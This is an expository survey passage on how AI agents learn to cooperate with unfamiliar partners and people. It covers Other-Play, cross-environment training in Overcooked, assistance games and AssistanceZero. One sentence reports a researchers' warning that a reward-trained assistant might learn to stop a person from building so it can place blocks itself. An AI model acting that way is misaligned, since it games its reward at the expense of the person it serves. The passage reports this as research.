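People change how they play in response to their partners, which makes them much harder to imitate. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that joins a hospital's surgeons. In each operation, each partner chooses a fast, balanced or cautious approach, so there are nine pairs of choices. After ten operations there are 9¹⁰ possible histories, or about 3.5 billion. A surgeon's next choice may depend on any part of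 that history, and an imitator has to guess after any history it has not seen. If each partner has N actions, there are N²ᵀ possible histories after T rounds, so the data needed for full imitation can grow exponentially with the length of the game.

An earlier version of the work, by Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, sets out two assumptions about the population that reduce this need. Each player has private payoffs, which need not match its partner's. The first assumption, consistency, is that each member does nearly as well as it could have done with its best single action, whoever it plays with:

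(1/T) × max over a of [(G(a, b₁) − G(a₁, b₁)) + … + (G(a, b_T) − G(a_T, b_T))] ≤ ε

Here aₜ is the member's action in round t, bₜ is its partner's, G is the member's payoff and ε is a small number. This quantity is also called regret, but unlike GOAT's measure, it compares a player's payoff with what its own best fixed action would have earned. The second assumption, compatibility, is that any two members do about as well together as they would in an efficient equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, and no other equilibrium is better for both.

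Even together, these assumptions do not let an agent cooperate without any data. The members might open with a private handshake of k moves that tells each player the other's preferences. If a newcomer has seen M of the N²ᵏ possible openings, and all are equally likely, it fails the handshake with probability

(1 − 1/Nᵏ) × (1 − M/N²ᵏ)

With three actions and a handshake of three moves, there are 729 possible openings. A newcomer that has seen 500 of them still fails about 30% of the time, and its partner may then treat it as an outsider for the rest of the game.

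With both assumptions, however, the agent needs to imitate people for only part of the game. Loftin and colleagues propose an imitate-then-commit strategy. The agent copies the population for the first T̃ rounds, long enough for the pair to reach a good outcome. It then commits to a fixed strategy, chosen so that the partner's best reply earns the partner at least about as much as before. A consistent partner will find a reply nearly as good as the best one.

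The main term in their bound on the partner's expected loss is

N^(2(T̃+1)) × |Θ| × T̃² × log K / K

where K is the number of recorded games and |Θ| is the number of possible sets of preferences. The exponent depends on the imitation phase T̃, not on the whole game T. With three actions and four rounds of imitation, the first factor is 59,049. If the agent had to imitate all 20 rounds of a game, it would be about 10²⁰.

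Dropping either assumption removes this advantage. If partners are consistent but not compatible, the agent cannot learn to cooperate well from some populations, even with unlimited data. If they are compatible but not consistent, they may punish the agent forever after one mistake, so it has to imitate at least one member of the population perfectly.

The result also assumes that the recordings include each player's payoffs. An agent using this method would have labels for people's preferences in its training data, although not for its current partner. The standard of success is also modest in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so a population that always defects satisfies both assumptions.

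### The cost of recording people

Human data is slow and expensive to collect, and Yu and colleagues also raise privacy concerns. Carroll and colleagues needed new recordings and new clones for every kitchen, and the clones for Forced and Circuit still scored well below the average person. In the human study, these were the two kitchens where training with a clone did not clearly beat the alternatives.

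A clone is also unreliable outside its data. It learned from games between two people, but the agent training with it may do things that no recorded person did. The clone then has no examples to base its response on, and reinforcement learning can exploit responses that happen to earn reward. Carroll and colleagues saw how fragile such models can be when they gave a clone to a planning program, which calculates its moves in advance instead of learning them. The program played well with the human proxy when it used an exact copy of the proxy to plan. When it used the other clone, made from the other half of the recordings, the program and the proxy often got stuck in a loop until the game ended, partly because neither ever acted randomly.

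As one remedy, they suggest recording people playing with the current agent, retraining the clone on those games and repeating this as the agent changes. That would correct some of the clone's mistakes, but every round would need more people and recordings.

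## The view that tasks and conventions matter more than partners

Designers who rely on populations of partners or recordings of human play have to make new ones for every kitchen. Some researchers think this effort addresses the wrong problem. One group argues that an agent should avoid arbitrary conventions, so that it matters less which ones its partner has learned. Another argues that practice on many tasks teaches habits that work with almost anyone. In their simplest forms, both approaches train an agent only with copies of itself.

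### Shuffling the labels

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues illustrated with the ten levers, starts from a list of the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of situations and actions that leaves the game unchanged. The nine levers with a reward of 1 can be rearranged in any order, which gives 9! = 362,880 symmetries. None of them moves the tenth lever, because its reward is different.

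If φ is a symmetry and π is a policy, φ(π) is the same policy under the new labels. For example, if φ turns lever 3 into lever 7 and π pulls lever 3, then φ(π) pulls lever 7. Where self-play maximises J(π, π), the objective of Other-Play is to

maximise over π: the average, over all symmetries φ, of J(π, φ(π))

Training on this objective uses ordinary self-play, except that each player gets its own random relabelling at the start of every game. The two players still share one policy, but they can no longer rely on "lever 3" meaning the same thing to both.

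Suppose a policy pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise pulls one of the nine others. Its relabelled copy also pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q, but otherwise it is equally likely to pull any of the nine. Their expected return is

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

This is 0.11 at q = 0, 0.25 at q = ½ and 0.9 at q = 1, which is the maximum.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if one designer trains an agent with Other-Play, a second designer whose agent will be paired with it can do no better than to use Other-Play too. The proof assumes that the labels mean nothing to either designer.

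They tested the method in Hanabi, where the players try to lay down cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They learn about their own hidden cards from hints about colour or rank. The symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the colours. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to an existing self-play method, with and without an extra task of predicting whether a card was safe to play or discard. They trained 12 agents of each kind:

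| Training | Score with its training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play with the prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play while barely lowering the score with the training partner. The prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, although it leaves the labels unchanged. Hu and colleagues think the task works by encouraging agents to act on what they know about the cards.

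Shuffling colours removes only the conventions that depend on particular colours. In one failed pairing of self-play agents, one player gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and the other took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play rules out conventions like this, but it still allows one in which a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", because rearranging the colours doesn't change that convention. One Other-Play agent learned this convention and was the worst partner for the best agent in its group.

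Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. On the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better 15 times, worse 3 times and equally well twice (p = 0.004).

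The self-play agent came from earlier work, so other details of its training may also have differed. It had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. A high cross-play score therefore does not guarantee that an agent will work well with people.

Before settling on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues tried training a population of agents, but the agents did badly in Hanabi cross-play. In hindsight, they found this unsurprising because such methods fail in the one-round lever game. Their result is weak evidence against varied partners in general, since Lupu, Cui and colleagues later got good cross-play in Hanabi with a different kind of population.

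### When people follow arbitrary conventions

Off-belief learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in 2021, goes further by changing how an agent interprets its partner's moves. During training, the agent assumes that every past move came from a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. A Hanabi hint then carries only the information the rules give it. If the partner says a card is blue, the agent learns that the card is blue and nothing about whether to play it.

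In the cat-and-dog game, Bob learns nothing from a light that Alice might have switched at random, so she does better to remove the wall. Designers can repeat the procedure, using each new policy as the assumption for the next round of training. Conventions then return gradually, but each builds on the previous policy rather than on an accident of training.

Both methods have trouble with people, because people often settle on arbitrary conventions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that human players use focal points, choices that stand out because of a shared background. They mention the puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet. The city's layout doesn't determine a meeting place, but people who know the city may well think of the same landmark.

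Suppose one of the nine equal levers is red, and 60% of people pull it while the other 40% pull the 0.9 lever. An agent that pulls the red lever earns 0.6 on average, and one that pulls the 0.9 lever earns 0.36. If the designers treat colour as a meaningless label, Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever, the worse option. If they treat colour as part of the game, the red lever is also unique, and Other-Play chooses it because it pays 1. If another of the nine levers were blue, the red and blue levers would be equally good choices, and Other-Play could settle on either. The designers therefore have to know which differences people notice, which they cannot learn by shuffling labels.

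The Hanabi test was fairly easy for Other-Play in this respect. The Other-Play agent gave hints that Hu and colleagues describe as untypical of seasoned players but easy to understand, and the human players knew the game but weren't experts. Playing with a group that has its own conventions would be a harder test.

Other-Play also depends on exact symmetries, which Hu and colleagues supplied by hand. In a kitchen where the pots and dispensers are not arranged symmetrically, no relabelling turns a clockwise route into an anticlockwise one. Two cooks who prefer different directions can still collide, but Other-Play has no symmetry between the routes to randomise over.

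### Changing the kitchen

If the kitchen changes in every game, an agent cannot memorise a route. It has to find the pots and work out how to reach them without blocking its partner. Supporters of varied tasks hope this will teach it something more general about cooperation.

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of varied tasks and varied partners in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They used four games: Overcooked, a simple version of Capture the Flag, a traffic game in which eight players must avoid collisions, and a game in which six players harvest apples that regrow only if they leave some unpicked. In one experiment, they trained agents by self-play on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on 100 new ones. In all four games, agents trained on more levels did better on the new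 ones, though they often did slightly worse on the levels they had trained on.

In another experiment, McKee and colleagues varied the number of agents that trained together, from one to eight in most games. They measured variety by estimating how often two randomly picked agents would choose different actions in the same situation. Larger populations tended to be more varied, but this improved performance in only some of the games.

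Varying the tasks therefore helped more reliably than varying the partners, though the comparison slightly favors varied tasks. The agents in each population learned together, which tends to make them alike. The population experiment also tested agents on levels they had trained on, while varied levels helped most clearly on new ones.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, made the stronger claim that varied tasks also prepare an agent for new partners. If J_m(a, b) is the return of policies a and b in kitchen m, their method aims to

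maximise over π: the average, over kitchens m, of J_m(π, π)

Fictitious Co-Play keeps m fixed and averages over partners instead.

A program generates each kitchen by taking only the walls of one of the five standard layouts and placing onions, plates, pots and delivery points at random. It makes sure that the cooks can reach at least one of each, chooses their starting positions, and rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees about half the time. This gives up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens.

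Jha and colleagues kept the five standard kitchens out of training so they could use them as tests. But the program rejects a kitchen only if its equipment is in the same places as in a test kitchen, so the agent still trains in kitchens with the same walls as the test kitchens.

The first test of the idea used a smaller game, where two agents score by standing on different green squares. The squares are equally far from both agents, so "red goes up, blue goes down" works as well as the reverse. The cross-environment agent scored 0.931 on a normalised scale with new partners on a layout it had not trained on, while an agent that responded perfectly to its partner would have scored 0.955. Fictitious Co-Play scored lower even though it had trained on that layout, and it failed when the squares moved.

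When Jha and colleagues added a pair of pink squares that earned the same reward, the number of equally good solutions rose from two to four. The cross-environment agent's score fell to 0.404, still above the population method's 0.251 and self-play's 0.083. Varied tasks therefore seem to reduce the problem of conventions but not remove it.

Unlike Other-Play, which shows the two players differently labelled versions of the same game, cross-environment training shows both players the same kitchen, however strange it is. A rule such as "pass oncoming cooks on the right" works in every kitchen, so nothing in the training discourages it. A separate training run could just as easily produce "pass on the left".

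Jha and colleagues trained every method in Overcooked for 3 billion steps. In cross-play on the five standard kitchens, the cross-environment agents did better on average than agents trained in those kitchens by self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T. E3T trains an agent with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, and adds a network that predicts the partner's next action. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero on 100 newly generated kitchens.

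More practice in one standard kitchen raised the cross-environment agent's score there but lowered its scores in new kitchens.

Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, who played in either the Ring or the Circuit kitchen. Their teams scored more with the cross-environment agent than with Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001), even though only Fictitious Co-Play had trained in the test kitchens. Teams with E3T, which uses neither a population nor varied kitchens, scored highest.

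People nevertheless preferred the cross-environment agent. They rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating than the others, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues observed that it was good at getting out of a person's way, even when this might reduce its reward. They suggest that the agent learned to avoid collisions as a general norm because doing so is useful in so many kitchens. They add that an agent that adapts to a poor player may score lower than one that sticks to its own plan.

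A later rerun makes the advantage over Fictitious Co-Play less certain. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, obtained these cross-play scores for the two methods and their own:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-environment training | State-Blocked Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
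| Cramped | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Cross-environment training again beat plain self-play in every kitchen, but it beat Fictitious Co-Play only in Ring, and only slightly. Cross-environment training ran for a hundred times as many steps, while Fictitious Co-Play had the advantage of training in each test kitchen. The two groups used the same published code for cross-environment training, so the ranking may depend on how each group set up the other methods.

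### Blocking parts of the task

State-Blocked Coordination, Kang and colleagues' own method, creates variants of a task without rebuilding it. It selects a state of the game and penalises agents for reaching it, so they have to find another way to do the job. If S̃ is the set of blocked states, the reward for moving to state s′ becomes

R − α if s′ is in S̃, and R otherwise

where R is the ordinary reward and α is the size of the penalty. In practice, the penalty also grows as the players get close to a blocked state, which makes learning smoother.

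The method trains two policies side by side. One is told which states are blocked and learns by self-play to work around them. The other, the cooperator, plays the ordinary game without this information. It plays half its games with copies of itself and half with partners that are avoiding some blocked state. In the latter games, it observes a cook taking an odd route but not the reason for it.

Blocking the wrong state can make a partner useless, for example if it can no longer pick up a plate. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how much return is lost by blocking a state s̃. If this loss is ΔV(s̃), they choose the state with a probability proportional to

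exp(−β × ΔV(s̃))

β rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first, all states are equally likely. By the end, a state that loses 2 points has a weight of 0.14, compared with 1 for a state that loses none.

The largest gain came in a game where four agents must spread out over four destinations. The agents can divide up the destinations in 4! = 24 ways, and each self-play run settles on its own division. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play reached 236 in cross-play, and State-Blocked Coordination reached 957.

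Kang and colleagues' result is better evidence for varied partners than for varied tasks, although they present their method as an alternative to collecting varied partners. The cooperator plays only the original game, and the blocked variants affect it only through its partners' behaviour. When Kang and colleagues removed those partners in the Circuit kitchen, the cooperator's cross-play score fell from 168 to 38. When they instead removed the copies of the cooperator, the score fell to 69, so the cooperator also needed partners that played normally.

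In a study with 40 people, State-Blocked Coordination scored highest in all five standard kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery. Participants also rated it the smoothest partner. However, Kang and colleagues tuned its penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, based on results in that kitchen. This probably helped its performance and would be harder to do for a kitchen the designers had never seen.

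### Varying partners and kitchens together

Varied partners and varied kitchens address different weaknesses, but the first attempt by Jha and colleagues to combine them lowered performance. When they trained their cross-environment agent with E3T's partly random partners, its average cross-play score on the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They thought that so much variation at once required a larger network and longer training.

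*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* describes a more successful combination from the same year. An agent trains in 6,000 generated kitchens with frozen earlier versions of itself, and practises most on the partner-kitchen pairs that give the lowest scores. In five new kitchens, it scored higher with a human proxy than did an agent trained by self-play on random kitchens. Part of this gain may come from choosing harder kitchens rather than adding partners.

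The most direct test of the combination is Cross-Environment Co-Play, the method in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Both the partners and the cooperator train across many generated kitchens, so the cooperator's objective joins the two averages:

maximise over π: the average, over kitchens m and partners p, of J_m(π, p)

The cooperator also learns to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen and the action it is about to take. If its partner is about to put an onion in a pot, a correct prediction must include that onion. The prediction task therefore rewards the network for keeping track of its partner, even without labels for the partner's behaviour.

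A simple foraging game separates the effects of partners and goal locations. Two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal locations. When the goals moved, self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed. Cross-environment training without varied partners still worked in new locations, but its score dropped with new partners. With new partners in new locations, it scored about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play.

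Two agents that each choose between two goals by a fixed rule, without adjusting to each other, should score about half. Moving the goals taught the agents to find them anywhere, but separately trained agents still did not learn the same rule for choosing one. This is the clearest evidence that varied tasks cannot fully replace varied partners. However, the game is small and depends entirely on a choice between equal options.

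In Overcooked, Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average cross-play score on the five standard kitchens, and it beat cross-environment training on 100 new ones. Its partners scored 0.299 on a measure of how much their actions differed in the same situation, compared with 0.309 for the Fictitious Co-Play population and 0.429 for CoMeDi's. Ordinary differences between training runs seem to have provided enough variety once the cooperator played with these partners in many kitchens.

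In the 73-person study of the method, each participant played one short game with each of six kinds of agent. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play and the four others, including cross-environment training alone. Participants also rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the others. Its training kitchens came from a generator based on Jha and colleagues', which reuses the walls of both test kitchens. The study did not include E3T, which had outscored cross-environment training when playing with people in the earlier study.

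The prediction task also complicates the comparison with cross-environment training, which lacked it. Cross-Environment Co-Play did clearly worse in cross-play without that task, so varied partners may not fully explain why it did better with people. The same applies to the foraging game if the agent used prediction there too.

To see what the cooperator had learned about its partners, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its internal activity. The classifier could tell whether a simulated partner came from early, middle or late in training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The same approach did not work on an agent that had only cross-environment training.

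The cooperator's actions also changed with its partner's skill. In one situation in Ring, one pot held two onions and a nearer pot held one. With a skilled partner, the cooperator usually put its onion in the nearer pot, apparently leaving the partner to finish the other soup. With a beginner, it more often completed the fuller pot itself, which guaranteed at least one soup. When the partners were people, the classifier's estimate of their skill loosely matched their self-reported experience with the game. The researchers note that the network tracks a partner's general skill level more than that partner's specific intentions.

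## The view that the partner's goal must be inferred

The Cross-Environment Co-Play agent learned to estimate its partner's skill, but it never had to infer its partner's goal, because both cooks received reward for soup in every kitchen. The case for explicit goal inference starts from this gap. Training with varied partners, human models or varied kitchens can prepare an agent to carry out a known task with someone new, but alignment also requires the agent to work out which task that person wants done.

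### Variety in actions and variety in goals

Let θ stand for the partner's goal, and let J_θ(a, b) be the return of policies a and b when the reward measures progress towards θ. The methods built on a known shared reward keep θ fixed and average over partners or kitchens. Training for an unknown goal has to average over goals as well:

maximise over π: the average, over goals θ and partners p, of J_θ(π, p_θ)

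where p_θ is partner p when it is pursuing goal θ.

Suppose agents in a kitchen are rewarded only for making onion soup. A helper can gain by noticing how fast the cook is and which way the cook walks, since this helps it decide where to stand and what to fetch. But the cook's behavior can't change the reward for the soup, even if training adds a hundred more cooks who take different routes. Training can therefore build "make onion soup" into the helper's habits.

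Now suppose half the cooks want tomato soup and half want onion soup, and the helper earns a point only when the cook gets the soup they want. A helper that ignores the cook and picks a soup is right half the time. A helper that watches which ingredients the cook picks up can do better, so training now favours helpers that infer the cook's goal.

An agent learns to infer its partner's goal only if that goal varies between training games, is hidden from the agent, and affects the agent's reward. Yu and colleagues trained simulated partners with different hidden preferences, but the cooperating agent's reward didn't depend on those preferences.

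### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game that meets all three conditions. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a robot, and proceeds as follows:

1. Chance draws a starting state and a goal θ from a distribution that both players know. Only the person sees θ.
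2. At each step, both players see the state s and choose actions, aᴴ for the person and aᴿ for the robot.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and the state changes.

This is a common-payoff game, like Overcooked, except that the robot doesn't know what earns points. Because both players receive the person's reward, the robot gains by learning θ, which determines that reward, and the person gains by teaching the robot. The designers don't have to reward learning or teaching separately.

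The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain someone's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot should not adopt the reward it infers as its own. For example, a robot that watches someone in the morning may correctly infer that the person wants coffee, but it should not try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes.

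### Two reaches for a tomato

The robot updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. Suppose a cook is equally likely to want tomato or onion soup. A cook who wants tomato soup reaches for a tomato with probability 0.8, and one who wants onion soup does so with probability 0.3, perhaps by mistake or to clear a counter. After one reach for a tomato, the probability that the cook wants tomato soup is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

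If the cook reaches for a tomato again, and the two reaches are independent once the goal is fixed, the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.320 / 0.365 ≈ 0.88

The robot's best action also depends on how many points a mistake would lose. Suppose adding a tomato to the pot gains 1 point if the cook wants tomato soup and loses 4 if it spoils an onion soup. The robot should then add one only if the probability of tomato soup is above 0.8. After one reach, adding a tomato would lose 0.36 points on average, so the robot should wait or do something useful for either soup, such as fetching a dish. After two reaches, adding a tomato would gain 0.38 points on average.

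So far the cook has acted as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this is generally not the best way to act in front of a robot that is learning. In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees the choice and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But a robot that expects people to work this way would conclude that the person clearly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. With this robot, the person does best by making one of each whenever θ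 is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task. A robot learned more about the rewards on a map from a demonstrator that visited several good areas than from one that went straight to the best area and stayed there. The demonstrators were programs, so the result shows that teaching this way would help a robot learn, but leaves open whether people do it.

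### Helping to build an unknown house

For years, researchers studied assistance games only in small worlds with at most about twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled them up in *AssistanceZero* to a building task based on Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

A person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Only the person sees the blueprint. Placing or breaking a block gives both players 1 point if it brings the grid closer to the blueprint and takes 1 point from both if it moves the grid further away. The assistant chooses its actions from what it has seen so far, not from the score. Laidlaw and colleagues took the blueprints from houses that people built in an earlier study, and kept some out of training for the tests. The assistant needs to know little about the house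 to help with some tasks, such as digging a foundation, but a lot to help with the final decorations.

They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint. When the blueprint was hidden, a simulated person needed about 200 building actions with or without the PPO assistant. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any.

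This is close to a direct test of the difference between a known task and an unknown goal, and the result counts against the view that varied goals are enough. PPO trained with many different houses and earned more reward for serving the person's goal, but it still didn't learn to infer that goal. The best of many variants built 7% of the house. It earned reward only for its own blocks, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn could be dangerous because an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

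AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and go by searching through possible moves. One neural network reads the history of the game, h, and produces four outputs: likely good actions, the expected future reward, the person's probable next action, and a probability for each kind of block in each cell of the blueprint. The search uses these to simulate what might happen next. Because the assistant can't see θ, it estimates the reward for each simulated step by averaging over possible goals:

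estimated reward = the sum, over all goals θ, of p(θ|h) × R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

For example, if a cell has a 0.73 chance of being a plank in the blueprint and a 0.27 chance of being empty, placing a plank there has an expected reward of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46.

With the same simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. A version without memory of earlier steps built nothing useful, which suggests the assistant relied on the game's history as well as the half-built house.

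The assistant still built 27% when the search was removed after training. Explicit prediction and planning may therefore be most useful for training the assistant, which can afterwards respond directly to what it has seen. Prediction also requires labels, because the network learned to predict blueprints by comparing its guesses with the real blueprints.

### Who stands in for the person

The assistant also needs a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, nine of them with a human helper, and compared eight models of a human builder. The table shows three of these models, with the share of a house that each built alone. A lower prediction error means the model better predicted the actions of people building alone.

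| Builder | Prediction error | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, trained only for reward | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, cloning combined with search | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-trained model built far too fast and predicted people badly. The clone predicted them well, but its small mistakes accumulated and it fell behind. The piKL model, which searches for moves that complete the house while staying close to what the clone would do, built at a human pace and predicted people well. Assistants trained with piKL models also worked best with the other simulated people, and those trained with purely reward-driven models did worst. These results lend some support to using human models even here, because an agent that infers goals from actions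 must know how people act.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant trained with this piKL model on 16 people. Each person built the same house once for practice, then four more times in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. On a five-point helpfulness scale, AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the human expert 4.0 and the imitator 1.7. People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

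These are good results for such a hard task, but the study was small, and the experimenters gave people their goals as complete blueprints. Someone building their own house might change their mind halfway through or not know what they want until they see it. The study also had no assistant trained with a varied population of partners, so it doesn't show how much that would help. AssistanceZero trained with a single model of a person and a huge range of goals, which is almost the reverse of Fictitious Co-Play.

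### Agreeing on a goal by learned signals

Each agent may also have several goals and choose which to pursue, which is an intermediate case between a single known goal and a goal that only one player knows. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2023), in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, studied two agents in a room with six landmarks. Of the 21 possible goals, six require a visit to one landmark, and the other 15 require the agents to cover two landmarks between them. Each agent earns reward only for its own goal and can't see the other's.

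If both agents pick goals at random, they choose the same cooperative goal in only 15 of 441 games, or about 3%. In many other games, at least one agent can't achieve its goal. For instance, if one agent needs landmarks 1 and 2 covered and the other needs 3 and 4, they can't both succeed.

Nisioti and colleagues let the agents coordinate through what they call the Goal-coordination game. Before each episode, a randomly chosen leader picks a goal and sends one of 30 messages, which have no meaning at first. The follower then picks its own goal based on the message. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every goal g and a column for every message m, and updates it after each batch of games:

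C(g, m) ← 0.9 × C(g, m) + 0.1 × (average reward in recent games with g and m)

The leader favours messages with high values in its goal's row, and the follower favours goals with high values in the message's column. A value that is 0.1 higher makes a choice about 20 times as likely. Neither agent gets a reward just for matching the other's goal, but matching becomes common because cooperative goals succeed more often when both agents pursue them.

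For the final test, the experimenters gave both agents the same goal. The average rewards after training were:

| How the agents chose goals in training | Test reward |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.828 |
| Same goal assigned in half the games, otherwise independently | 0.913 |
| Goal-coordination game | 0.914 |
| Same goal assigned in every game | 0.917 |

Learned signals thus did almost as well as central control. However, assigning the same goal in half the games achieved 96% of the gain from assigning it in all of them, so the agents needed a fair amount of practice on shared goals but did not need to share a goal in every game.

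Showing each agent the other's goal did not help by itself. The agents learned to expect little reward when their goals were incompatible, but they still did no better than agents that couldn't see each other's goals. Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to the large number of impossible games. Another method got worse when they gave its policy both goals, so a policy that takes both into account may also have been harder to learn. An agent rewarded only for its own goal has no reason to help with its partner's, even if it knows what that goal is.

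The followers could infer a leader's goal without adopting it. When cooperative goals gave four times the reward of individual ones, a follower whose leader signalled that it was going to landmark 6 would sometimes choose the goal of covering landmarks 2 and 6, go to landmark 2 and leave landmark 6 to the leader. It used what it had learned about the leader's goal to get more reward for itself, though this did the leader no harm.

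The agents may also have learned private conventions. Agents that always trained on the same goal as their partner tended to divide the landmarks between them, and each went to its preferred landmark in 92% of games, compared with 72% for agents that chose goals independently. Nisioti and colleagues tested agents with the partners they had trained with, so a new partner might not understand their messages or division of labour. The experiments also used only two agents and a fixed list of goals.

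### The costs of inferring goals

An agent that infers goals needs a prior, an estimate of how likely each goal is before the partner acts. If only one cook in five wants tomato soup, two reaches for a tomato raise the probability to 0.64, not 0.88, and the helper should still wait. A goal with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the cook does, so a helper whose prior covers only tomato and onion soup can never conclude that the cook wants mushroom. AssistanceZero got its prior from a collection of houses, so that prior would be of little use for helping someone build a bridge.

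*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that there may be no true goal to infer. Assistance games assume that a person has a utility function, which ranks every outcome on a single scale. If some values can't be compared on one scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, the robot is trying to infer a function that doesn't exist. This matters little when the goal is a blueprint, but much more when an assistant has to weigh someone's career against their family.

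The agent also needs a model of how goals lead to actions, and a wrong model can make it confident in the wrong goal. Suppose the tomatoes are next to the door, so cooks who want onion soup reach for them 60% of the time instead of 30%. Two reaches then justify a probability of 0.64 that the cook wants tomato soup. A helper with the old model would believe 0.88, add a tomato and lose 0.8 points on average. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' navigation task, the robot did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was fairly efficient but not perfect. It learned nothing when it assumed random behaviour, and when it assumed perfection, it expected the same path for too many different goals.

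The remaining problem is computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single planner can solve the game for both players, which is much easier than solving a general game with private information on both sides. But at every step, the planner must specify what the person would do under each possible goal. With five actions and 20 goals, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, ways to do this. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant.

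There is still no practical way to solve assistance games exactly in general. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games that are easy to solve because the person can reveal the goal with one well-chosen action. For a repeated version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods that in the long run earn at least about 63% as much reward as the best pair of policies. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. AssistanceZero has no such guarantee, and its training simulated 100 possible continuations for each of about eight million decisions.

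Some robotics researchers avoid these difficulties by correcting a person's individual commands, for example by steering a shaky movement towards what an expert would do. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes such methods as effective at improving single actions. But the methods don't infer which task the person has in mind or plan a series of steps towards it, and they may perform poorly on tasks unlike those they were trained on.

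## Do results with simulated partners hold for people?

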